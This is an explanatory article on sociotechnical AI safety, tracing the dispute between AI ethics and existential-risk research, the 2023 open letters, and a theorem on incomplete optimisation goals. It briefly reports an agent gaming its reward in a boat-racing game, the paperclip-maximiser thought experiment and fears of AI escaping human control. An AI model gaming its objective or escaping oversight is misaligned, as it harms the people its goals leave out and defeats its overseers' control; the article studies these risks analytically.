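# Sociotechnical AI safety as a bridge between AI ethics and catastrophic-risk research

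## The two research communities and early attempts to reconcile them

Sociotechnical AI safety researchers study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) by examining AI models together with the people who use them or are affected by them, the institutions that deploy them, and the incentives those institutions face. The term became common from 2023, when some researchers tried to join two traditions that had developed separately. These were AI ethics, which deals with the harms that deployed systems do to people today, and catastrophic-risk research, a part of AI safety that deals with very large or irreversible harm, including human extinction. Disputes between the two communities, and attempts to resolve them, began before 2023.

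### AI ethics

Researchers in AI ethics study the fairness, accountability and transparency of AI systems and the harms those systems cause today. They publish mainly at two annual conferences that began in 2018: the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). However, the information scholar Shazeda Ahmed said in the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that people who work on social, labour and political questions around AI, including herself, do not necessarily call their work AI ethics.

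AI ethics researchers usually study systems already in use, such as software that screens job applicants or ranks welfare claims. Face recognition in policing has produced some of the best-known cases. In January 2020 Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for stealing watches from a shop. Face-recognition software had matched a still from the shop's security video to his driving-licence photograph. Williams spent about thirty hours in custody.

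A claim of harm in this tradition normally rests on a case like that one or on a measurement. In a well-known 2018 study, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs erred on at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and on up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Researchers in the field disagree about how much weight numbers should carry. Widder (2024) argues in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* that common practices such as model cards (short documents that report how a model performed in tests) give quantified evidence too much authority and push aside the testimony of people who have experienced the harm.

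### AI safety, alignment and existential risk

AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing harm. Taken literally, this definition covers everything in the paragraphs above, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?* that many people in the field do not talk about it that way, and people disagree about how broad the field should be. Up to 2022, people who called their work AI safety worked mostly on alignment and on the loss of human control over advanced systems.

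Alignment means making an AI system's behaviour conform to intended goals or values. This is difficult because a designer has to express a goal in a form a machine can pursue, and the expressed goal may leave out most of what the designer cares about. The standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which a very capable machine has the single goal of making paperclips. Because almost any resource can serve that goal, the machine takes the resources people need to live. Its instructions leave out the rest of human welfare, so it is indifferent to people rather than malicious. A harmless version of the same fault appeared in 2016, when researchers at the AI company OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program never finished the course, but it outscored human players by circling in a lagoon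 and hitting the same targets repeatedly.

On Overthink, Ahmed summarised the alignment programme as finding out what human values are, encoding them in an AI system, and then testing whether the system keeps to them in varied circumstances. Whose values to encode is an open question that the two communities later argued about.

Existential risk is the possibility of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The worry that machines might cause it is old. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of a catastrophe of machine dominance as machines became more capable. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the argument its modern form. Its most committed audience was effective altruists, who use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good, and longtermists, who hold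 that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions now. If future people count, the loss from extinction includes all of their lives as well as those of everyone living, so even a small probability of it can matter more than a present harm. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which grew out of effective altruism, ranked problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. According to Ahmed, it argued for AI safety on the grounds that many people already worked on ethics and hardly anyone worked on existential risk.

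Much of this work developed outside universities. Researchers posted it on web forums, often without peer review, and others built on it within days. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, they shed academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths. Their evidence also differed because they could not test machines that did not exist. They relied instead on thought experiments, forecasts and small demonstrations like the boat race. Critics found this evidence weak. Baum (2016) reported the view of Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, that superintelligence was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". The computer scientist Andrew Ng compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

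### The meaning of "sociotechnical"

A sociotechnical view treats a technology and the people, institutions and incentives around it as one system. Testing a face-recognition model alone can measure its error rate, but a wrong match does harm only when someone acts on it, as Detroit police did when they arrested Robert Williams. The report on the match warned that it was only an investigative lead. Detectives still put Williams's photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not seen the theft in person. She picked him out, and the police took her choice as confirmation. A better model would make such matches rarer, but a rule against building a line-up on a match alone could have prevented this arrest without any change to the model. Ahmed made a similar point on Overthink about Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, in which welfare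 algorithms harm poor people through both the software itself and the social forces built into it.

### The "epistemic culture" of AI safety

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) asked how the AI safety community develops and sustains itself. They call it an epistemic community, meaning a group with clear shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. They argue that the followings of effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk had merged into one.

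Ahmed began the work in 2022 with four colleagues at Princeton. The method was qualitative. The team first looked at the FTX Future Fund, a grant-making body that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried financed, and at the job boards of 80,000 Hours. In the published study they trace where the community's central ideas came from and then analyse four "sites" at which members make and pass on knowledge:

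- online community-building, through web forums and career advice;
- forecasting of when advanced AI will arrive and what it will do;
- AI safety research papers;
- prize competitions.

The paper argues that community-building and the production of knowledge reinforce each other. It illustrates this with a hypothetical computer-science student who wants to work on the ethics of the technology she is learning to build. She joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, and chooses a career based on what she has read. She ends up at a company that builds language models, and in her spare time she reads forum papers on making them safer. The people who taught her what the problem is also supplied her friends and her reading. Members of the community then take its assumptions with them into industry, universities and policy organisations. In 2022, the Future Fund sped this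 up with large grants to the community's organisations, media and research. The fund dissolved after FTX went bankrupt, but the community carried on.

A companion project, listed with the first in a Princeton CITP seminar notice, studied the daily work of alignment researchers. Ahmed said on Overthink that the team asked these researchers what working on alignment means and how they would know they were making progress. She described most of the people she has interviewed as very earnest. Not all of them identified as effective altruists or believed in longtermism.

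The study is good evidence about how a small group could become confident in its views with little outside review. It is weaker evidence on whether those views are wrong, since a forum and a careers service can spread a true belief as easily as a false one. It also does not show that AI safety is more closed than AI ethics, because Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine other communities. AI ethics has its own conferences, reading lists and funders, which are open to the same kind of study. Ahmed is also a participant in the argument, and on the podcast she called the AI safety community's fears speculative.

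### Proposals for reconciliation, 2018 to 2021

Before 2023, most people described the split as one between researchers who cared about near-term AI and those who cared about long-term AI. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, named these factions "presentists" and "futurists". In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) proposed dividing the field instead between people who develop AI out of intellectual interest and "societalists", who care about its effects on society. Presentists and futurists would both be societalists. He proposed that they work together on three things: changing the norms of the profession so that more AI researchers care about consequences, supporting technical work that makes both present and future systems safer, and backing policy that serves both groups' goals.

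Three further proposals followed. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, a two-page comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called the perceived disconnection between the two sides a mistake. They argued that people worried about the long term should attend to present issues, because the research directions, policies and collaborations forming now could significantly affect later outcomes. They also suggested that people worried about the present could use the other side's forecasting and contingency planning. Their proposal asked each side to pay attention to the other's work, but did not challenge the idea that the camps differed in time horizon.

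Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, attacked that idea. They collected definitions of "near-term" and "long-term" from the literature and found that the words meant different things to different writers, sometimes within one definition. Miles Brundage, for example, had defined near-term issues by when they arise (society is "grappling with" them today) and long-term issues by how advanced the technology is. Prunkl and Whittlestone separated four dimensions, each a matter of degree:

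- **Capabilities:** does the research concern current AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- **Impacts:** does it concern immediate effects on society or effects much further into the future?
- **Certainty:** does it concern effects that are fairly well understood or more speculative ones?
- **Extremity:** does it concern effects at every scale, or does it give priority to very large ones?

Separating capabilities from impacts reveals a neglected kind of question, about the long-term impact of systems that already exist. Injustice that today's algorithms perpetuate might lead to irreversible inequality, and applications that use large amounts of data might permanently change what people expect of privacy. Such questions don't clearly belong to either camp. Prunkl and Whittlestone said that most of their own work lay in this area.

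The remaining dimensions describe motives. Researchers usually have to choose between working on the most extreme outcomes, which requires speculation, and working on well-understood problems. The paper suggests that this trade-off is perhaps a central driver of the divide. The divide rests on moral disagreements, such as whether people alive today or the worst off have a special claim, and empirical ones, such as how fast AI will progress and whether anybody can usefully prepare for it.

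Prunkl and Whittlestone illustrate the harm confusion can do with an exchange from 2016. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never depended on its coming soon. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's view, the two sides really disagreed about how important and tractable it is to work on the risk now, a question neither had discussed. Prunkl and Whittlestone recommend that researchers say which dimension they mean by "near" or "long", state the assumptions behind their priorities, and try to understand other people's, and that conferences and journals make room for the debate. Their analysis is the sharpest of the three, but better communication resolves only misunderstandings. Someone who puts the worst off first and someone who puts future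 generations first may still compete for the same grant, even if they understand each other perfectly.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, accepted that some disagreements would last and looked for a way to act despite them. They borrowed the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement from constitutional law, where it means that parties agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Such agreements suit cases where the underlying dispute looks intractable and the parties share an urgent practical problem. The classic example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which let governments with incompatible philosophies endorse the same list of rights.

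Stix and Maas named four areas of AI policy where this could work: norms for publishing research that others might misuse, regulation of military AI, protection of public debate from AI-enabled disinformation, and protection of citizens from opaque systems that shape their behaviour. In the last area, a critic of surveillance by technology companies and a longtermist can support the same law for different reasons. The critic wants to limit such systems because they manipulate people now, while the longtermist fears that one generation could use them to impose its values on all later ones.

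Stix and Maas used historical cases to argue that the two communities should reconcile quickly. A public feud in 2003 between K. Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced nanotechnology to a caricature and may have weakened its researchers' influence over policy. By contrast, policymakers listened to the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 to set common standards for recombinant DNA, and to the scientists who argued against missile defences and helped prepare the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Three selected cases cannot prove that unity produces influence, though Stix and Maas were suitably cautious about the nanotechnology case.

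They also acknowledged the device's weaknesses. An agreement that leaves out the reasons for it may collapse without warning when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out its limits. It may also cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. They thought the worst outcome was agreement on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything and hides the dispute. They therefore wanted every agreement tied to a concrete measure, such as a certification scheme with specified safety tests.

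By the start of 2023 this literature had offered good reasons to cooperate but little guidance on how to do research together. Prunkl and Whittlestone had described an area between the two camps but supplied no methods for working in it, and Stix and Maas had dealt only with policy. Nobody had tested the proposals, and Stix and Maas called their map of the disagreements an indicative sketch that interviews or surveys would improve. The calls for cooperation had also come largely from the existential-risk side, since each of the three papers had at least one author at an Oxford or Cambridge institute known for work on existential risk. Neither of the two longer papers dealt with money or with who has the standing to define AI's problems, although the events of 2022 had made both hard to ignore. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, still found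 the ethics and regulatory communities struggling to keep both kinds of risk in mind, and warned that they could fail to manage either.

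## The dispute of 2023 and the call for a sociotechnical approach

In 2023 the disagreement became a public quarrel. The success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released the previous November, gave both communities an audience among journalists and governments, and they competed for it with open letters. The best-known call for a sociotechnical approach to AI safety followed in July.

### The letters and statements

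The dispute began in March, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on existential risk, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. They described an "out-of-control race" to build digital minds that nobody could understand, predict or reliably control. They asked whether society should risk losing control of its civilisation, and whether it should let machines spread propaganda and take over people's jobs. Their policy requests included new regulators, independent audits, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm and public money for technical safety research. According to the institute's *FAQs about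 FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the pause would not affect systems already on the market.

More than 27,000 people had signed by early May. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had co-written one of the earlier papers on reconciliation. Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio for their work on neural networks, refused to sign. He told Connecticut Public (2023) that if the research stopped in America it would happen in China.

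In its first footnote, the institute cited both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others. "Stochastic parrot" is their name for a language model that strings words together by probability, without understanding them. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that Google forced Gebru out in December 2020 after a long disagreement over the paper's release. Google later forced out Margaret Mitchell, a co-author and former leader of its AI ethics team.

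On 31 March, Gebru and her "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors published a reply through the Distributed AI Research Institute, which she had since founded (DAIR, 2023). They agreed with some of the Future of Life Institute's recommendations, such as watermarking, which they had proposed in 2021. But they thought that the talk of "powerful digital minds" directed attention to imaginary dangers and away from real ones: the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also argued that the language itself does harm, because people who believe there is a mind behind a chatbot trust its output too readily and hold the machine responsible for what its builders did. They objected, too, to a footnote that listed eugenics among technologies with "potentially catastrophic effects" that society had paused. They pointed out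 that eugenics had done actual harm and was still going on.

They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to take responsibility for their products' output. They also named people who should have a say: migrants who face automated border controls, workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering the output of AI systems, artists whose work companies have taken, and gig workers. The pause letter's signatories had written that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions, but left the safety rules to AI laboratories and independent experts.

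The signatories had raised propaganda and the power of technology leaders, so DAIR's claim that they had addressed none of the ongoing harms was too strong. However, they had asked for nothing on working conditions, data or discrimination. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell similarly complained that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

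Hinton retired from Google that spring to speak freely about AI's dangers. On CNN on 2 May he said that the concerns of Gebru and her colleagues "aren't as existentially serious" as machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. Read literally, this is close to a truism, because a biased hiring program does not threaten humanity's survival. But it also ranked the two concerns, and Mitchell objected to the ranking. O'Brien (2023) reported the next day, in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*, that she accused Hinton of skipping over discrimination and hate speech "to worry about something farther off". She was also upset that he had not spoken out when he held power at Google, especially after Gebru's removal. Bengio told O'Brien that both the short-term and long-term dangers were very serious.

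On 30 May Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They did not call for a pause or any other measure, so people building the most advanced systems could sign without changing their work. According to a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short text might open up discussion. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks that the world was already grappling with, but the sentence itself, which was the part most people read, mentioned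 none of them.

Members of the FAccT community answered in June, at their annual conference in Chicago. They wrote that they had long anticipated the harms of AI systems "of all levels of complexity and capability" in their research, from algorithms that deny people life-saving healthcare to language models that worsen misinformation. They said they had also developed ways to design, audit or resist such systems, which policymakers should now use in full. More than 250 people eventually signed, among them Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. VentureBeat reported that when Nelson shared the statement, she cited a working group's view that present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" both needed urgent attention.

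The signatures suggest some overlap between the two camps. At least five people signed both the pause letter and the FAccT statement: Ó hÉigeartaigh, Vincent Conitzer, Zachary Kenton, Roman Yampolskiy and Andrew Critch, who founded an organisation devoted to existential risk. But five is a small share of the statement's 250 signatories, and nobody had to give anything up to sign both.

### The stereotypes each side held

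By December the dispute had produced two caricatures, which *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes and rejects. The paper calls them "Ethics" and "Alignment", capitalized, because the usual names are all unfair. "Near-term" makes one side sound short-sighted, although bias and inequality will persist for the foreseeable future. Using "safety" only for extinction risks implies that discrimination does not threaten the safety of those who suffer it.

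| | "Ethics" | "Alignment" |
|---|---|---|
| Main worry | Bias, inequality, mistreatment of workers, imbalances of power | Human extinction |
| Nature of the problem | Social | Technical |
| Recent excitement about AI | Unjustified | Justified |
| Human control over AI's effects | Large, so builders are fully responsible | Limited by economic and strategic pressures |
| Effective altruism and longtermism | Rejects them | Acts on them |

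Many AI ethics researchers felt that alignment researchers belittled their expertise. Companies had fired some ethics researchers for raising concerns, and often the same companies were now investing heavily in alignment. The ethics researchers also thought the alignment side was better organised, recruited more students and placed more sympathisers in influential positions. They considered its science careless because few of its members explained how AI would cause extinction.

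Alignment researchers complained that critics met their concern about uncontrollable AI with insults instead of sound arguments. Critics called language models "spicy autocorrect", for example, or compared the concern to a religion. Some claimed that the whole concern was rooted in racism or eugenics, which alignment researchers considered unfair. Others who shared the concern described the subject as taboo and said that anyone who raised it risked mockery and worse job prospects.

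*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* traces many of these complaints to a disagreement about facts. Alignment researchers generally expect that, if the technology keeps developing, somebody will eventually build autonomous systems that people cannot control. Ethics researchers put the chance of that in the foreseeable future at close to zero. This affects how each side sees the other's motives, because someone who considers a danger negligible has reason to wonder why others keep bringing it up. Relations worsened when alignment researchers went to ethics conferences and asked people directly why they dismissed the risk. Such directness may be normal in their own community, but their hosts felt interrogated.

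That story is an anecdote, and the paper relies on articles, social media posts and participants' experience rather than a survey. It also withholds some references to protect individuals, so readers cannot check every complaint. Its claim that the camps overlap has better support, since anyone can compare the lists of signatories.

### Lazar and Nelson's argument

The philosopher Seth Lazar, a member of FAccT's executive committee, made the case for a new approach with Nelson that July in the journal *Science*. Lazar and Nelson, in *AI safety on whose terms?*, accepted that AI safety mattered but objected to how narrowly the field understood it. Their argument can be reconstructed in seven steps:

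1. AI's dangers, both current and potential, arise from a technical system that operates inside larger systems of people, companies and institutions.
2. The prevailing agenda for AI safety is technical and concentrates on the model. It leaves out the incentives of the organisations that build and deploy the model, and the power those organisations have over other people.
3. Work on one part of a system cannot reliably remove dangers that come from the other parts.
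4. The technical agenda is therefore inadequate by itself.
5. Companies and governments are already setting the field's priorities. AI companies say they are investing heavily in safety, while they cut the "trust and safety" teams that deal with harms from current systems. Britain has put £100 million into a taskforce on the most capable models.
6. A company with a commercial interest in AI will tend to favour a definition of safety that leaves that interest alone.
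7. Safety research therefore needs a sociotechnical approach, and the companies should not decide its terms by themselves.

Steps 3 and 6 are assumptions that the argument needs to reach its conclusions. The account of what the technical agenda leaves out matches Lazar's short summary of the article in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*.

A well-aligned model might not be enough to prevent harm. Suppose a welfare agency buys a language model to check claims and, to save money, instructs it to reject every claim with a missing document. The model complies, and many people who are entitled to support lose it. An alignment researcher would find no fault in the model, because it did exactly what the agency intended. A remedy would have to come from the agency's rules, a right of appeal or the law.

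Somebody who fears uncontrollable AI could reply that good institutions are useless if nobody knows how to control the machine. This is a good reason to continue technical research, which Lazar agrees is necessary. Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society reported his view, at a workshop he co-organised there in November 2023, that deep technical work should be combined with an equally robust understanding of incentives and power. But the reply doesn't show that technical research is sufficient. The pause letter's signatories had themselves described a race between laboratories, and the incentives of a race may lead a laboratory to skip safety work it knows how to do if a rival is about to release first.

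Some people on the safety side reached the same conclusion. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch (2024) argued that no technical field, including technical alignment, is sure to help humanity however others apply it. He wrote that AI researchers would like to find such a field so that they need not think about corporate ethics or geopolitics.

The case against relying on technical work alone is therefore strong, but its implications for who should set the agenda are less clear. DAIR had demanded a say for the people most affected by AI, and Lazar and Nelson's title raises the same issue. But a laboratory whose technical agenda leaves out institutions and incentives could fill that gap by hiring sociologists, economists and lawyers. Its research would then be sociotechnical, but the public would still have no part in choosing its aims.

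Two further premises could close the gap. The first, about knowledge, is that people subjected to a system notice failures that its designers miss. Robert Williams, for instance, knew at once that the match was wrong. This is a reason to collect such people's evidence, but it doesn't require giving them control over research. The second, about legitimacy, is that deciding which risks to accept, and for whose benefit, is a moral and political choice, so the people who bear the risks have a claim to take part in it. This supports a much stronger role for them, but it comes from democratic theory and would hold even if technical research were excellent.

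Even if both premises hold, having a say is different from setting the agenda. Affected people disagree with one another, and future generations, who have the most to lose from extinction, cannot take part. A public with real control might also choose priorities that advocates of public control dislike. The Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future. The argument supports giving affected people influence over which harms count and how much risk is acceptable, but less authority over how to measure a harm or which technical method to try.

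### Concentrated power as a common cause

A more political argument for cooperation appeared within effective altruism in 2023. According to this argument, both sides fear what could happen when a few companies can make decisions that affect most of humanity without being held to account. If AI is only a stochastic parrot, these companies are using the promise of superintelligence to excuse the damage their flawed products do, and if superintelligence is close, they are gambling with everyone's life without permission. The two communities can keep disagreeing about which is true, because the same actors are responsible in both cases and many of the remedies are the same.

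Those remedies included control of the computing power needed to train large models, competition law, legal liability for harmful output and support for copyright lawsuits. The argument was partly about tactics. Ethics researchers had been better at countering hype, whereas some safety advocates had perhaps sped up AI development by stressing how powerful it would become. Safety researchers brought urgency and a willingness to regulate research as well as products. The proposal was a broad campaign to restrain the companies, modelled on the coalitions that had held back solar geoengineering and genetically modified crops.

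This goes further than the agreements on single policies that Stix and Maas had proposed, because it also offers a shared diagnosis. The diagnosis fits some dangers better than others. For example, a publicly owned laboratory under strict democratic control could still lose control of a system that nobody understood. The remedies can also conflict. If companies published their models for anyone to download, they would have less power over everyone else, but more people could misuse the models. People who worry mainly about monopoly may welcome that, but those who worry mainly about engineered pandemics will not. One objection from within effective altruism was that coalition members might stop saying what they believe for fear that their allies would find it weird. Supporters accepted that this was a real drawback, but replied that a coalition also brings in knowledge that neither side has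 alone.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The most common accusation in 2023 was that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. People outside ethics research made it too. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to such critics, quotes a *Nature* editorial headlined with a call to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Aidan Gomez, who co-invented the transformer design behind modern language models and by then headed an AI company, told O'Brien that talk of an extinction-level event was harmful to "real pragmatic policy efforts".

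Some critics added that the distraction benefits the companies. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* accepts that talk of existential risk can help them shape regulation, recruit staff and attract investors, because a technology that might end the world also sounds extremely valuable. Some ethics researchers wanted the other side to admit this before any reconciliation. The suspicion was reasonable, since three chief executives were among the signatories in May. But a warning can be useful to a company and still be true, and a six-month halt to training would have hurt the leading laboratories considerably.

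The distraction charge can be about what ordinary people worry about or about what institutions do. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether it holds for ordinary people's worries. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They preregistered the experiments, which means that they recorded their plans before collecting the data and so could not adjust the hypothesis to fit the results. Participants saw one of three kinds of news headlines, which presented AI as a catastrophic risk, stressed its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. If the charge were correct, people who read about catastrophe should afterwards have been less worried about immediate harms such as bias.

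Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks but did not reduce their concern about current harms. The large sample and preregistration make this good evidence against the idea that people swap one worry for the other. Participants were also much more worried about immediate risks than about existential ones. This weakens the assumption that the public would put extinction first if it could set the agenda, despite the poll that the Center for AI Safety cited.

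The experiments do not show what happens in institutions. A reader can worry about two things at once, but a grant that pays for alignment research cannot also pay for a study of welfare algorithms, and a legislature has limited time. Hoes and Gilardi measured what people reported after reading headlines, not what funders paid for, which experts ministers consulted, or what years of repeated coverage might do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as though it were human, likewise interprets the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the questions about funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites Andrés Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make well-documented harms harder to see.

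The evidence on institutions from 2023 is limited and mixed. Distraction could explain the cuts to trust and safety teams that Lazar and Nelson mentioned, but companies also cut staff to save money, and nobody had shown that the savings went to research on extinction. Politicians' attention sometimes expanded to cover both concerns. In May the White House called in the heads of the leading companies to discuss near-term and long-term risks together. In November Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of threats to humanity as a whole and to individuals and communities, although Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, worried that she had still tied policy to the idea of "safe AI". Speeches and meetings also commit fewer resources than budgets do. To show distraction in an institution, a researcher would have to find money, staff or legislative time that would have gone to present harms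 but went to extinction risk instead.

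## The workshops and research agendas of 2023 and 2024

Lazar and Nelson made their case in a short article that left open what researchers in sociotechnical AI safety would work on. Over the following year, people from both communities took up that question at a workshop at Stanford University and in a jointly written research agenda.

### The Stanford workshop

On 16 and 17 November 2023, Lazar held the Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety with Anne Newman of Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society and Vanessa Parli of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The organisers wrote in Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* that they wanted to stop AI safety from becoming a narrowly technical field. They scheduled twelve talks, each with a discussant, often from a different background. According to Stanford HAI's *November 16 Agenda*, Nelson responded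 to a computer scientist's talk on alignment, and two OpenAI employees responded to talks on geopolitics and on corporate transparency. Google DeepMind and Anthropic sent speakers, so the companies that Lazar and Nelson did not want to set the field's terms were well represented.

*Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) records the talks and the objections to them. Several speakers disagreed about what an AI system should be aligned with. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut argued that alignment researchers wrongly assume a single set of human desires, when people dispute what they want and need. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech proposed aligning systems with a community's norms instead of with values, partly by training them on stories, which show how people expect one another to behave. When the audience asked who would determine the norms, Riedl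 answered that it should be the group that interacts with the system. His answer leaves open which members would speak for the group and what would happen to its minorities.

Participants also disagreed about who should help govern AI. Marie-Therese Png of Oxford wanted people in the Global South to have a share in it, arguing that concentrated power lets AI developers rely on cheap labour there while the people have little say in how the systems are assessed. Participants found it hard to say who would qualify. A rule that admitted only current users, for example, would leave out communities that did not yet have the technology but would feel its effects. Some also worried that long consultations would delay justice.

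Speakers from Google DeepMind and Anthropic presented STELA and Collective Constitutional AI, two experiments in which members of the public helped write rules for language models. The audience questioned whether an exercise run by a leading developer could make those rules legitimate, and the DeepMind speakers acknowledged the concern about companies leading democratic projects.

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI raised a more technical doubt about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to tune language models. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the first model to score well on those predictions. Lambert pointed out that this assumes, among other things, that preferences stay the same over time and across contexts and that developers can sensibly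 combine different people's preferences. Outsiders could seldom check these assumptions, because most companies kept their reward models private. Many participants thought RLHF came too late in a model's development anyway.

Ahmed suggested that AI ethics researchers could learn from how the AI safety community recruits and organises. Audience members observed that rapid progress in AI had led safety researchers to pay more attention to dangers that could arise within five to ten years, which narrowed the gap between near-term and long-term concerns.

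### Hadfield-Menell's argument for inclusion

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, gave the most technical argument for including more people. He based his talk, "You Can't Have AI Safety Without Inclusion", on a theorem he had proved with Simon Zhuang about the danger of giving a machine an incomplete goal.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, imagine a person who cares about several features of the world, which they number from 1 to *L*. A state *s* of the world assigns a value to each feature. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

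- The person's utility *U(s)* is continuous and rises whenever any feature rises.
- Resources are limited. A state is feasible only if *C(s)* ≤ 0, where *C* is continuous and also rises with every feature. Once the resources are fully in use, one feature can rise only if another falls.
- Each feature has a lowest possible value.
- The person gives the machine a proxy, which is a simplified goal that covers only *J* of the features, with *J* smaller than *L*. The proxy is continuous and rises with each feature it covers.
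- The machine keeps changing the world, through feasible states, until the proxy is as high as it can be.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if this process settles, every feature missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. Suppose it settled with a missing feature above its minimum. The machine could then lower that feature slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy covers. This would raise the score, so the process could not have settled.

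A second theorem gives a condition under which overall utility must fall. The condition is that, for every utility level *u*, the set of states with *C(s)* ≤ 0 and *U(s)* ≥ *u* is compact (here, closed and bounded). Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction will either exhaust resources or make things worse than *u*. Provided that a missing feature can sink low enough, this condition holds if and only if utility eventually falls to *u* or below for every *u* and every incomplete proxy, whichever *J* features the proxy includes.

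Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy their program optimizes covers only the first two. Total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls as the program reduces diversity and well-being to increase revenue and engagement. They also find an eventual loss of utility with every other pair of features.

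At Stanford, Hadfield-Menell kept the mathematics but reinterpreted the features. According to his abstract in Stanford HAI's *November 17 Agenda*, each feature could represent how a different person defines value, so a proxy that leaves out a feature leaves out that person's definition. He concluded that optimising such a proxy can be expected to harm the excluded people, and that technology which aligns an agent with one person's or organisation's values is dangerous.

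Suppose three people each care about one good, and each starts with 4 of the 12 units available. True welfare is the sum of the natural logarithms of their shares, so an extra unit matters more to someone who has little. An optimiser counts only the first two people.

| Shares | Measured score (two people) | True welfare (three people) |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 3.22 | 3.91 |
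| 5.9, 5.9, 0.2 | 3.55 | 1.94 |
| 5.99, 5.99, 0.02 | 3.58 | −0.33 |
| Approaching 6, 6, 0 | Approaching 3.58 | Falls without limit |

The optimiser takes the third person's share because the share is a resource and her loss does not affect the score. Most of the damage comes at the end, when the measured gains are tiny. Someone who watched only the score would see steady improvement throughout.

### How the conclusion can fail

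Total welfare falls because it is calculated with logarithms. If welfare were simply the number of units, it would be 12 at both the start and the end. The third person would still lose everything, because the first theorem would still apply, but the second theorem would not. Hadfield-Menell's claim that optimisation harms excluded people therefore requires fewer assumptions than the claim that it makes society as a whole worse off, which also depends on how one weighs one person's loss against other people's gains.

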